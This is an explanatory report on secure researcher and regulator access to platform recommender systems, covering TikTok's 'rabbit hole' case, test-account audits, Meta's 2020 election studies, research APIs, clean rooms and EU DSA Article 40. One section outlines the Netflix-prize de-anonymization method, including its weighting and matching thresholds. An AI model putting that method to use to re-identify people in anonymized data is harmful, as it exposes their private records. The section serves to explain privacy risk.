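# Giving Independent Researchers and Overseers Secure Access to Platform AI Systems

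## What do outside overseers need to see, and why can platforms not simply publish it?

Online platforms run AI systems that rank posts, target advertisements, moderate content and answer users' questions. Secure access means the legal and technical arrangements that let outsiders check what those systems do without exposing users' data. An overseer is anyone outside the company who does this checking, such as an academic, regulator, auditor, civil society group or government institute. Most of the evidence overseers need is in the company's private logs, models and experiments, and much of it records what individual people watched, clicked and typed.

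TikTok's For You feed, for example, is a personalised stream of short videos. A recommender system, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees, picks some videos, records how the user responds, updates its estimate of what she engages with, and picks the next videos accordingly. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022) points out that such a system learns from responses to its own earlier choices. It can therefore reinforce its existing picture of a user and lead her into an increasingly narrow range of content. Theoretical models show this effect clearly, but whether it happens to real teenagers, how often, and with what kind of video are empirical questions.

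On 6 November 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced that it had preliminarily found that the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's "For You" feed broke the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The Commission faults both TikTok's assessment of the risk and its measures against it (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The Commission says TikTok's own risk assessments had already identified some of the issues (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). The finding is not final, and TikTok can contest it.

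### The kinds of evidence

The charge that a feed harms teenagers breaks down into narrower questions, and each calls for its own evidence.

| Evidence | Question it answers about the feed |
|---|---|
| Public posts | What sad or suicidal material is on the service, and who posts it? |
| Exposure data (records of what the system showed to whom) | How much of that material reached users, and in what order? |
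| User attributes, such as age, country or survey answers | Do 13-year-olds, or teenagers who are already unhappy, see more of it? |
| Results of internal A/B experiments | Does the recommender system cause the exposure, and would another version reduce it? |
| Code and model weights (the numbers a model learned in training) | Which signals does the system use, and how does it combine them? |
| Internal documents | What did the company know, and what did it decide to do? |

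Public posts are easy to confuse with exposure data, which shows what people see. A search can turn up many videos about suicide without showing whether anybody watches them. Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) describes one that had already reached more than 400,000 users when the feed recommended it to a test account posing as a 13-year-old. Overseers can use exposure data to compute rates such as the "violative view rate", the estimated share of all views that go to content that breaks the platform's rules. Platforms use this rate themselves, according to *Evaluating recommender systems in relation to the dissemination of illegal and harmful content* (Howard, Neudert and colleagues, 2023).

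An average of this kind can hide the people who matter most, and finding them also requires data on user attributes. Researchers at Meta, which owns Instagram, surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year about how often Instagram made them feel bad about their bodies, then manually sampled what those teenagers had seen over three months. For the 223 who often felt bad, "eating disorder adjacent" content made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive content because Meta had built them to detect rule violations, and most of this content broke no rules. The public knows this only because Reuters saw Meta's document on the study, which was marked not for distribution. The Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More 'Eating Disorder Adjacent' Content to Vulnerable Teens* carries the Reuters account.

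Even with that data, Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish the causal direction. Instagram may make teenagers unhappy, or unhappy teenagers may go looking for such posts. An A/B test can help separate the two explanations. The company randomly divides users into groups, gives each group a different version of the recommender system, and compares the results. Twitter began a very large A/B test in 2016, when it withheld its new recommender system from a control group that continued to see posts in reverse chronological order. Huszár and colleagues later compared over 11 million users in that group with over 46 million who had the recommender system. They found, as Knott and colleagues recount, that the system amplified every category of political content they examined. A comparable test for the teenage feed might give a random group of teenagers a feed that ignores how long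 they watch each video, then count the sad videos in both groups' feeds. Users in different groups talk to one another, which blurs the difference between the groups, but this flaw is small compared with those of the alternatives.

An overseer who has a platform's code and model weights but no logs cannot tell what a particular teenager saw, because that also depends on the videos on offer that day and on her own history. Knott, Hannah and colleagues (2021), in *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance*, ask for evidence about the effects of algorithms rather than their internal design, partly because companies can supply it without giving up their intellectual property. Overseers also need internal documents, which can show what a company knew when logs cannot. Instagram research from March 2020, which became public in 2021, warned that the app's Explore page could send users deep into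 harmful content. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2023), in *Oxford experts call for better access to platform data*, propose adding records of the controls that platforms offer users, whether people use them and whether they work, along with the posts that users flag and the automated decisions that follow.

### What outsiders can learn without permission

Overseers can collect some of this evidence without the platform's agreement. The simplest method is scraping, in which a program copies public pages in bulk. It yields posts and their public counts of likes and views, but no record of who saw what. Recommendations collected without logging in are not much better. Knott and colleagues point this out about a 2019 study of some 800 political YouTube channels, which found that recommendations tended to lead viewers away from extreme channels. The researchers used data from YouTube's public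 interface, which shows what an anonymous viewer with no history would be recommended. Recommender systems tailor their results to each viewer's history, so the researchers could not observe the personalised recommendations in dispute.

Automated test accounts, or "sock puppets", get closer because they build up a history. Amnesty began with accounts run by hand. In July and August 2025, a researcher used three accounts to pose as 13-year-olds in France, watching videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipping everything else. Within 20 minutes, almost all the videos in the three feeds were about mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive. In less than three hours, all three feeds had included videos expressing suicidal thoughts.

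Amnesty's technical partners then automated the test in order to measure the effect:

1. They downloaded the viewing history of one of the manual accounts.
2. New accounts watched the first 150, 200, 250, 300 or 393 videos in that history, each for as long as the original account had.
3. After a 30-minute wait, which gave the system time to update, the researchers collected at least 201 recommendations per account. They sent no responses back, so that the collecting would not itself steer the feed.

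In Amnesty's experiment with 12 automated accounts, sad videos made up 4.9% of what one pair of accounts had watched and almost 13% of what TikTok then recommended to them. When sad videos made up 7.6% of the history, their share of recommendations rose to 16%. Self-harm videos produced a weaker response. Amnesty itself calls the sample relatively small, and each percentage rests on 402 recommendations to two accounts, which are much less informative than recommendations to 402 teenagers would be. Still, the experiment directly challenges TikTok's statement that it breaks up concentrations of such content. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) argues that the Commission's finding closely echoes the experiment, though she writes from Amnesty's side.

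Other teams have used test accounts to look for missing safeguards. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso et al., 2025) compared teenage and adult accounts and found, in preliminary results, minimal differences in what TikTok showed them. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, covered only four topics, one location and ten days because its accounts needed powerful machines to analyse video in real time and people to monitor them continuously. Each simulated teenager was new to the app and had a single interest, whereas real adolescents have several interests and often years of history.

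Researchers can get real users' histories from volunteers, who install software that logs their browsing or download their records from the platform and donate them. But volunteers select themselves, and Knott and colleagues suspect that the users most open to radicalisation are also less likely to share their data. Something similar may be true of a teenager hiding self-harm from her parents. The records can also be incomplete. When Amnesty's partners exported the histories of their automated accounts, 10–15% of the videos the accounts had played were missing, and the researchers could not tell why.

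None of these methods can measure effects across the whole population. Amnesty's accounts show what the feed does to a user who behaves in a certain way, but finding out how many French 13-year-olds behave that way requires TikTok's logs. Without that number, nobody can tell whether one teenager in ten or one in ten thousand falls into the rabbit hole.

Knott and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no outside method properly tests causal claims about users. Researchers can change a test account's viewing history and observe how the recommendations change, but they cannot observe how the recommendations change a person, because no real user is behind the account. Outsiders have therefore tried using volunteers. In one study, young adults in East Jerusalem, all new to Twitter, used the service for four months, half of them with an account set up to give the recommender system no information about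 their existing contacts. The researchers found no overall difference in radicalisation, only differences that depended on the structure of a person's social network. The group was small, and nobody could be sure that the participants had followed their instructions. A platform has neither problem, because it can change the feed for millions of people who go on using it as usual.

### Why publication fails

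A platform could delete the names from its logs and publish the rest. Netflix did something similar in October 2006, when it offered a million dollars for a better film recommender and released 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers for contestants to use. Each record held only film ratings and their dates. Netflix assured subscribers that even if they knew all their own ratings, they probably could not reliably find them in the data.

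Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed how an attacker can find a person's record in an anonymized dataset of film ratings. The attacker knows a few films that the target has rated, with rough dates, and scores every record by how well it matches. Films with fewer ratings count for more. Each film's weight is 1/log(*n*), where *n* is the number of subscribers who rated it, so a film with 100 ratings weighs two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. The attacker accepts the best-scoring record only if it beats the runner-up by more than 1.5 standard deviations of the scores, and otherwise concludes that the target is not in the data. With eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates up to 14 days off, this procedure singled out 99% of records. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days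 were enough.

Making a dataset larger does little to protect the people in it, as a short calculation based on the paper's general argument shows. Suppose someone else's record has at most an even chance of matching any one fact the attacker knows about the target. The probability that it matches *m* randomly chosen facts is then at most (1/2)^*m*, so the expected number of false matches among *N* records is at most *N* × (1/2)^*m*. For Netflix's 480,189 records, 26 facts bring that number below 0.01, and a dataset a thousand times larger would require only ten more. Real attacks need far fewer facts than this worst case because most subscribers' tastes were so particular that no other record in the data closely resembled theirs.

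To show that the danger was real in practice, Narayanan and Shmatikov took the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film site IMDb and looked for the same people in the Netflix data. They found two, whose records matched better than the next-best candidates by 28 and 15 standard deviations. One person's private ratings suggested his political and religious views. The sample was too small to estimate how many subscribers an attacker could identify this way, and the paper presents the result as a proof of concept.

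A log from a video feed has the same structure, with many more entries per person. A classmate who remembers sending a girl three videos on a certain afternoon might be able to pick out her record and then read everything else the feed had shown her. Adding enough noise to the data to prevent this would also spoil the data for research.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) lists security and intellectual property alongside privacy as legitimate reasons for companies to refuse. A recommender system's exact objective is a valuable trade secret. Howard and colleagues warn that publishing the system's details can also help people game it. Amnesty found users disguising the word "suicide" with an emoji that seems to have escaped TikTok's moderation for years, and a public description of the filters would show such users which disguises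 still work. Less respectably, companies may also want to keep evidence from their opponents. Lawsuits against Meta over harm to children have prominently cited its leaked research, and findings that a company published itself could be used the same way.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal hardened these attitudes. In the mid-2010s Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, collected Facebook data through a personality quiz. About 270,000 people installed the app, but it could also collect data about their friends through Facebook's interface for outside developers. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected in total. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this in 2015 and demanded that both delete the data, but could not verify that they had. After newspapers exposed the affair in March 2018, Facebook sharply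 restricted the data available through its interfaces, and researchers who had no part in the affair lost data they had relied on. The scandal also gave every platform a precedent for treating an academic's request as a privacy risk.

### Five design choices

Between publishing everything and refusing everything lies a range of designs. They differ in how they answer five questions:

- Who is admitted?
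- Which data may they use?
- Where does the computation run?
- What may leave?
- Who checks that the data and the output are genuine?

Most of these questions are familiar to statistical agencies, which have long let researchers work on confidential census and tax records. Their usual guide is the Five Safes. The Bennett Institute's *The 'Five Safes' Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023) traces the framework to a description of the Virtual Microdata Laboratory, a secure facility at the UK's Office for National Statistics. The framework's website, Five Safes, presents its parts as questions. Is this use of the data appropriate, lawful and ethical (safe projects)? Can the users be trusted (safe people)? Could the data themselves disclose somebody's identity (safe data)? Does the facility limit unauthorised use and mistakes (safe settings)? Could the results reveal anybody's identity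 (safe outputs)? An agency can consider each part separately but must judge them together, so a strict setting can make up for detailed data.

In the Five Safes, safe people and safe projects correspond to the choice of whom to admit, and the other three correspond to the choices of data, place and output. The framework does not address the last question, whether the data are genuine. This is reasonable for a statistics office, which has little motive to mislead the researchers it admits, but a platform under investigation may have such a motive.

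*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes a system as having structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with the knowledge. A bomb-sniffing dog, for example, shows that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents. The paper describes three obstacles to sharing information this precisely. The copy problem is that whoever receives a copy of information controls its further use, as Facebook found with Kogan. The bundling problem is that it is often hard to share one fact without others, as when a driver's licence used to prove age also reveals an address. The recursive oversight problem is that a trusted intermediary who sees everything also needs oversight.

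Their framework has five components, which they explain through a letter. Applied to the question of how many sad videos TikTok shows to 13-year-olds, they look like this:

- Input privacy, the envelope, means that the researcher can compute the answer without reading any child's history.
- Output privacy, which in a letter means leaving sensitive matters out, ensures that nobody can work back from the answer to a particular child.
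- Input verification, the signature, shows that the log is TikTok's real one.
- Output verification, the wax seal, shows that the agreed calculation produced the answer.
- Flow governance, a safe that only the recipient can open, prevents anyone from changing the rules without the consent of those with a stake in them.

The paper is optimistic about technical tools for all five, and several of its contributors belonged to OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds such tools. It acknowledges that the tools enforce whatever rules their designers choose, good or bad.

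The main access designs answer the five questions as follows:

- A platform-run interface admits the applicants whom the platform approves, offers mostly public data, and lets them take copies away, usually with no outside check on completeness.
- A clean room holds more sensitive data in a locked analysis environment and lets out only results that somebody has checked.
- Vetted access under Article 40 of the DSA gives a public authority, instead of the platform, the decision about which researchers and which data to admit.
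- Remote execution, the basic step of federated access, keeps the data with the company, which runs the researcher's code and returns approved output.
- Differential privacy restricts what may leave, usually by adding random noise that limits how much any one person's data can change a result.
- A secure enclave moves the computation into a hardware-protected area that the machine's owner is meant to be unable to read, and provides a signed statement of which code is running there.
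- A zero-knowledge proof deals with the checking alone, by proving that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs.

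## What can researchers see when the platform runs the access?

Platforms have supplied most of the access that researchers have had so far. The company decides who may come in, which data they may use and for how long, and it usually runs the computers too. Sometimes it invites academics to work alongside its staff, but more often it offers a clean room or a research interface to public data. The invited academics have seen by far the most, including exposure data and experiments on real users, but there have been very few of them.

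### Research by invitation

Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One in 2018 as an intermediary between Facebook and academics. A company will not let outsiders publish freely from all its data, and academics cannot accept a company's veto over their findings, so King and Persily proposed dividing the work between two groups of academics. A commission of senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, find out what data Facebook had and negotiate what it would release, but would not publish from that access. Other academics could then apply to use the released data and publish what they found.

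The main release, the Facebook URLs dataset, came out in February 2020, almost two years after Facebook announced the partnership. It shows how many people saw, clicked and shared links on the site. Facebook added noise to the counts to protect users. In 2021 an outside researcher found a serious error in the counts. Meta's *Policy guide* forbids researchers from sharing results until Meta has reviewed them.

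In 2020 Facebook's internal researchers approached Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who chaired Social Science One committees, about a more ambitious partnership to study the coming US presidential election. The two picked 15 more academics. Facebook (2020) promised not to pay any of them or restrict their questions or conclusions.

According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the academics proposed the questions and designs, and Meta (formerly Facebook) could refuse only on legal, privacy or practical grounds. The lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis and the text. They registered their plans before any data were available, and Meta could not block a result. But Meta paid for the research, and only its staff handled individual users' records. The academics helped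 write and check the code, and could watch over a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it.

### The 2020 election experiments

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether political "echo chambers" on Facebook make people more extreme. An internal Facebook classifier gave every adult user in the US a score from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning), and each page or group received the average score of its audience. For a random subset of the 23,377 participants, Facebook then lowered the feed ranking of all content from friends, pages and groups on the participant's own side. It used the strongest setting that did not leave some people's feeds nearly empty. The change lasted from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and participants answered surveys before and after election day.

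Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treated group saw. Yet there was no detectable change in any of eight measures of political attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. The sample was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

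*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a companion experiment that replaced the recommender system's selection with a chronological feed, newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8% and the share of uncivil posts fell by 43%. A third experiment removed reshared posts, which cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% but left participants knowing less about the news. Neither change significantly affected polarization.

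The partnership also tested the effects of deactivating accounts. Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023, updated 2025) reports that this experiment included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Some deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the election, while the control group did so for only the first of those weeks. The longer break had small effects. It improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *US 2020 Election Study*.

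Outsiders could not have run these tests with scrapers or test accounts. The partnership also produced statistics on the entire US user base, about 231 million people a month. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side, but only a fifth of users got more than three quarters from like-minded sources.

The null results cover less than the headlines about them implied. Of 14.6 million people who saw the invitation on Facebook, 1.3% agreed to take part. Participants who kept the normal feed spent 73% more time on the platforms each day than the average monthly user. The experiment ran for three months around a bitterly contested election, which may have been too short or too late to change anyone's politics. People with a chronological feed also still saw posts from friends whose own feeds the recommender system had arranged.

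### "Independence by permission"

Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project for three years, including more than 500 hours of meetings. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but concluded that the project should not be a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission".

Wagner explained why in an interview with Hendrix, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023). Some academics wanted to design new versions of the feed and test whether these reduced polarization or helped people believe true things, but Meta would not allow it. The experiments could weaken or switch off parts of the existing feed, but they therefore could not show whether a better feed was possible.

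The academics also relied on Meta's staff to learn what data they could ask for. Former employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for network data, which shows who is connected to whom, and understood the answer to be no. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said that network data would have been possible and that another team was using a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

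Meta also guided the order of the work. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and they had told Wagner that these were the least likely to find large effects. There was an innocent reason, since experiments are quicker to analyse than studies that merge several kinds of data. But the first papers published were also the ones that suited Meta best. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, presented them as further evidence that Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarization. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quotes Wagner on the null results and asserts that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

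Wagner's objection holds even if everyone acted in good faith, because the academics could not find out for themselves what else Meta's data might have shown. He does not say that Meta steered the findings, and none of this proves that it did.

### A feed that changed during the experiment

An experiment that compares two versions of a feed is hard to interpret if one version changes partway through. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that this happened in the chronological-feed experiment, which used Facebook's normal feed as the control condition. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency, or "break-glass", changes to the normal feed, many of them meant to push down untrustworthy news. The published article on the experiment did not report these changes.

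Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the normal feed than in the chronological one. Readers could conclude that Facebook's recommender system ordinarily protects people from misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues used the URLs dataset to track views of more than a thousand news outlets over the surrounding year. The share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24% after the election, then recovered in the spring.

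As a rough calculation, suppose the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy items and the normal feed 59. If the emergency changes cut the normal feed's number by 24% throughout the study, it would have been about 78 without them, which is 22% below the chronological feed instead of 41%. The true correction could well be smaller, since more than a third of the experiment took place before election day. It could also be larger, because election misinformation may have surged just as Meta was suppressing it. The two studies also define "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge these complications and claim only that the changes may explain a considerable part of the difference.

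Guess and colleagues had cautioned that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues accept this but reply that the ranking changed during the study itself. In Meta's favour, the press and a congressional committee had described the emergency measures, but the public still doesn't know the exact timing and effect of most of the 63 changes. Przemyslaw Grabowicz, Bagchi's senior co-author, applauded the stricter feed in a press statement reported by Courthouse News. But his group worries that a company that knows it is being studied could temporarily improve its feed.

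Other academics can apply to reanalyse the election data at SOMAR, the University of Michigan's social media archive. The lead researcher needs a doctorate or similar degree, an ethics review and an agreement signed by their institution, and must do all the work inside the archive's clean room.

### Research interfaces

Far more researchers have used research interfaces than have joined partnerships. An application programming interface (API) lets a researcher's program request records from the company's servers, such as every public video with a certain hashtag. This saves a lot of labour. *WhichTok?* (2026) describes one project that collected 165,000 TikTok videos this way.

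For years Twitter's API was the most popular because it was free. One researcher wrote in Fortune (2023) that he had used it as "a massive focus group" he could observe almost in real time. Twitter, now X, withdrew free research access in 2023. The next year Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a "post-API" period in which demand for independent evidence has grown while access to it has narrowed.

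X first replaced free access with monthly plans. By the end these cost $200 or $5,000, as Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, recounts. Since February 2026 it has charged by use, with free access only for "public utility" apps, according to Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026). Small projects may now pay less than before, though a study of millions of posts still needs a budget. The main interfaces currently compare as follows:

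| Interface | Who can use it | What it returns | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| X API | Anyone who pays | Public posts and accounts | Price per request |
| TikTok Research API | Approved academics in the US and Europe | Public videos by adults, comments and accounts | 1,000 requests and 100,000 records a day |
| YouTube Researcher Program | Students and staff of degree-granting institutions, without ties to Google | Details of public videos worldwide | Larger quota on request |
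| Meta Content Library | Approved academics and nonprofit researchers | Public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads | 1,000 queries and 500,000 records a week |

YouTube's program is the least troublesome on paper. Its *Program Terms & Conditions* promise researchers enough quota for their project if they can justify it, and let them publish scores they devise themselves, such as a video's level of political polarization. NetLab UFRJ's *YouTube*, an assessment by a Brazilian university laboratory, rates the underlying interface well for completeness and timeliness.

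All four return posts, sometimes with view counts, but no exposure data. A researcher therefore could not use TikTok's interface to learn how many sad videos reached 13-year-olds. She could not even count the videos that 13-year-olds make, because the interface leaves out creators under 18.

### What the interfaces leave out

Researchers have also found that the interfaces do not reliably return the public data they are supposed to provide. For *Beyond the margin of error*, Pearson, Silver and colleagues (2025) had two teams, one studying tobacco and the other elections, compare TikTok's interface with its website. For data collected before July 2024, the interface's view counts were regularly too low by several orders of magnitude. TikTok appears to have fixed this later that year, but the fix came too late for any researchers who had already published using the earlier data.

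In *TikTok's Research API*, Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025) checked whether videos were missing from the platform's research interface. Most of the team worked at AI Forensics, a nonprofit that audits algorithms. They started with about 260,000 videos from viewing histories that volunteers had donated. The interface returned nothing for 70,239 of them and gave no useful reason, so the team scraped the public pages to see which videos still existed.

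About 36% of the missing videos had been deleted or made private. Repeated requests recovered 18%. The researchers had requested videos in batches of 100 and found that a few deleted videos could make the interface drop public ones from the same batch, so they requested the missing videos again one at a time. This took about 64 days because of the daily limit. They could not retrieve the other 46%, or one in eight of the original 260,000 videos, even though anybody could watch them on TikTok.

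Some of the 70,239 missing videos came from Canadian creators, whom TikTok excludes for reasons it has not explained, and almost 10,000 were advertisements. TikTok's own videos were also missing, including one with more than 30 million views in which its chief executive responded to a proposed US ban. The team found no explanation for 21% of the missing videos. In a second test, the team sampled ten videos from each of 339 creators whose videos had appeared in the German feed. The interface returned all ten for only 69.3% of the creators and none for 1.5%, including The Sun, a British newspaper with 30 million followers on TikTok. TikTok's staff received the findings in advance and agreed to a meeting, but had given no public explanation when the team published.

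In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested whether the platforms' official research tools return the posts that appear in a user's feed. They ran one test account on Instagram before the 2024 US election and one on TikTok before the 2025 German election, both set to engage with political content. Their software saved everything the platforms sent to the browser, over 4,000 posts in all. When they looked for the same posts through the research tools, they found about 75% of those from TikTok and 50% of those from Instagram.

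The two shortfalls have different causes. By early March 2025, 23.3% of the TikTok posts had disappeared from the service itself, which probably explains most of the TikTok shortfall. Their loss still biases research because posts don't disappear at random. Only 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others, and between a third and two fifths of the vanished posts had passed 100,000 plays. An overseer who examines the platform after an election will therefore tend to find it cleaner than voters did, whether moderators or the posters removed the material.

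The Instagram figure reflects a rule that Meta has since relaxed. Its library once gave researchers full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which excluded 49.35% of the posts in the test feed. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024, which would exclude 11.45% of the same posts, and to 100 a year later, which would exclude 2.47%. This is an improvement, but a follower threshold makes little sense for a feed meant to find audiences for unknown accounts.

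Even for posts researchers can find, much of the context is missing. Instagram sent the browser 236 data fields about one post, while Meta's research interface supplied 100. Meta does not document the fields, so Bekavac and Mayer had to guess their meanings from the names. Some of the missing fields appear to record the platform's own decisions, such as fact-checks, content warnings and limits on sharing. Neither company's tools include live streams or the short-lived posts called Stories.

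The study used only two accounts, both political and active near elections, so its percentages may not hold for other topics. Its general finding agrees with the AI Forensics audit, which used different methods and real people's histories. Both teams could measure the gaps only because they had collected data without going through the platform's interface.

### Inside a clean room

Meta offers its full research interface only inside a clean room. Its web tool, which works in an ordinary browser, gives just 14 pieces of information about a post. A project in the clean room goes like this:

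1. The lead researcher describes the project and the data it needs. CASD, a French centre for secure data access, reviews the application, which typically takes two to three weeks. Meta may take another two to three weeks to process it, and then grants access for two years.
2. She logs in through a locked browser window and opens a notebook, a document in which she can write and run code.
3. She searches for, say, public Instagram posts that mention self-harm, and analyses the results in Python or R. She can bring in ready-made machine-learning models to classify them.
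4. She asks to take her results out. Meta's own environment automatically strips the data from her notebook and releases code, charts and images, but not tables or summary statistics. Meta's *Secure computing platforms* announced a review service that was due in early 2026.
5. On the first of each month, Meta deletes her saved results, so that posts which users have removed do not survive in her files. Projects on systemic risks in the EU are exempt.

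Researchers can use the University of Michigan's clean room instead of Meta's environment. Staff there check each export and can approve tables and statistics. The clean room has cost $371 a month since January 2026, plus $1,000 for a new project, while Meta's environment is free. Meta does not ask to see manuscripts before publication, so these researchers have more freedom than users of the URLs dataset had.

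A researcher cannot export raw data from either place, or combine it with outside data without Meta's written permission. Meta also gives every post a new identifier and does not let researchers look posts up by their web address, so if a volunteer donates her Instagram history, an overseer cannot directly look up the posts she saw. Bekavac and Mayer had to match their posts using automated searches and then by hand.

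TikTok's version, the Virtual Compute Environment, is stricter. It is for civil society groups and other researchers outside universities, who cannot use the ordinary interface. TikTok's *Getting Started*, updated on 26 November 2026, describes two stages. In the first, the researcher explores a random sample of up to 5,000 records a day and writes a script. In the second, she submits the script, which runs on all the public data without her involvement. TikTok checks that the output contains only aggregates, such as averages, regression coefficients or word clouds, and emails her a link to download it.

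Averages can answer some questions well, and this environment includes videos by minors, which the ordinary interface lacks. But the researcher never sees the full data, so she cannot examine the videos behind a surprising number, follow one suspicious account, or check which records TikTok left out. *Exploring TikTok's Virtual Compute Environment (VCE)*, by the Slovak research institute KInIT, adds that the practice sample covers only creators with at least 25,000 followers and that failed scripts produce no error log. A script that works on the sample may therefore fail on smaller accounts without the researcher learning why.

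*Unpacking TikTok's Data Access Illusion* (Alvarado Rincón, Denkovski and colleagues, 2025) describes how Democracy Reporting International, a civil society group, tried to use TikTok's clean room to monitor Germany's February 2025 election. The group submitted scripts in January and February but never received a results file. TikTok gave it one login for the whole organisation, did not answer its request for more, and later appeared to have revoked that login without explanation. KInIT's *When Research APIs Close the Door* recounts that KInIT asked for the ordinary interface but got the clean room instead, with a password that did not work. These are two users' experiences, both from 2025, and TikTok has since improved its documentation.

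Alvarado Rincón and colleagues object to any use of a clean room for public posts, since any user can see them and academics can download them. Some protection is arguably justified, because a bulk copy of public posts can be used to profile people and preserves what they later delete. But this reason applies equally to researchers at universities and charities, and TikTok's rules treat the two differently.

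### Who decides whether it continues

The company's control over access also affects research before it starts. Seiling and Graf, who track applications for platform data in the EU, have found that application forms tend to shape what researchers say they will study (reported in Bruns, 2026, *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms*). A researcher who depends on one company's data for her next paper also has a reason not to annoy the company, though nobody has measured how often that changes a research plan.

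Platform-run access limits long-term studies most. To learn whether a feed is becoming safer, an overseer needs the same measurements year after year, but platforms have repeatedly ended or changed the tools that supplied them. When Bagchi and colleagues published in September 2024, Meta had not updated the URLs dataset since 2022. Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures* notes that Meta also set up no partnership for the 2024 election. The 2020 experiments have therefore not been repeated, although the feed has since changed.

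The political scientist Munger, in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, thinks this is a fault of the whole approach. He considers the 2020 studies the best work of their kind, but argues that platforms change too quickly for anyone to replicate such precise estimates or know where else they apply. He wants regulators to compel platforms to measure and disclose their own effects. That would make the evidence less dependent on a company's goodwill, but the company would still do the measuring.

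## How does a researcher win a legal right to platform data in the European Union?

Article 40 of the EU's DSA already requires part of what Munger wants, by obliging very large platforms and search engines to give data to regulators and researchers. According to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, independent researchers previously either worked in a legal grey zone, at risk of retaliation, or depended on close collaboration with the companies. This obligation applies to services with over 45 million monthly users in the EU once the Commission has designated them. By September 2026 it had designated about 25, including social networks, shops, porn sites and, most recently, ChatGPT (Bruns 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*).

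### Three routes to the data

The text of the article, which the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reprints, provides three routes:

| Route | Who can use it | Which data | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 40(1) | The Commission, and the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base | Whatever is necessary to check that the company obeys the DSA | The authority that asks |
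| Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers at research organisations | Non-public data for one project | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
| Article 40(12) | Researchers without commercial interests, including those at nonprofits | Data that the public can already see on the service | The platform, at first |

The regulators in the table are Digital Services Coordinators, the national authorities for the DSA. Under Article 40(3), they and the Commission can also require a company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender system. Researchers have no right to such an explanation. The authorities, however, may use what they obtain only to monitor and assess compliance.

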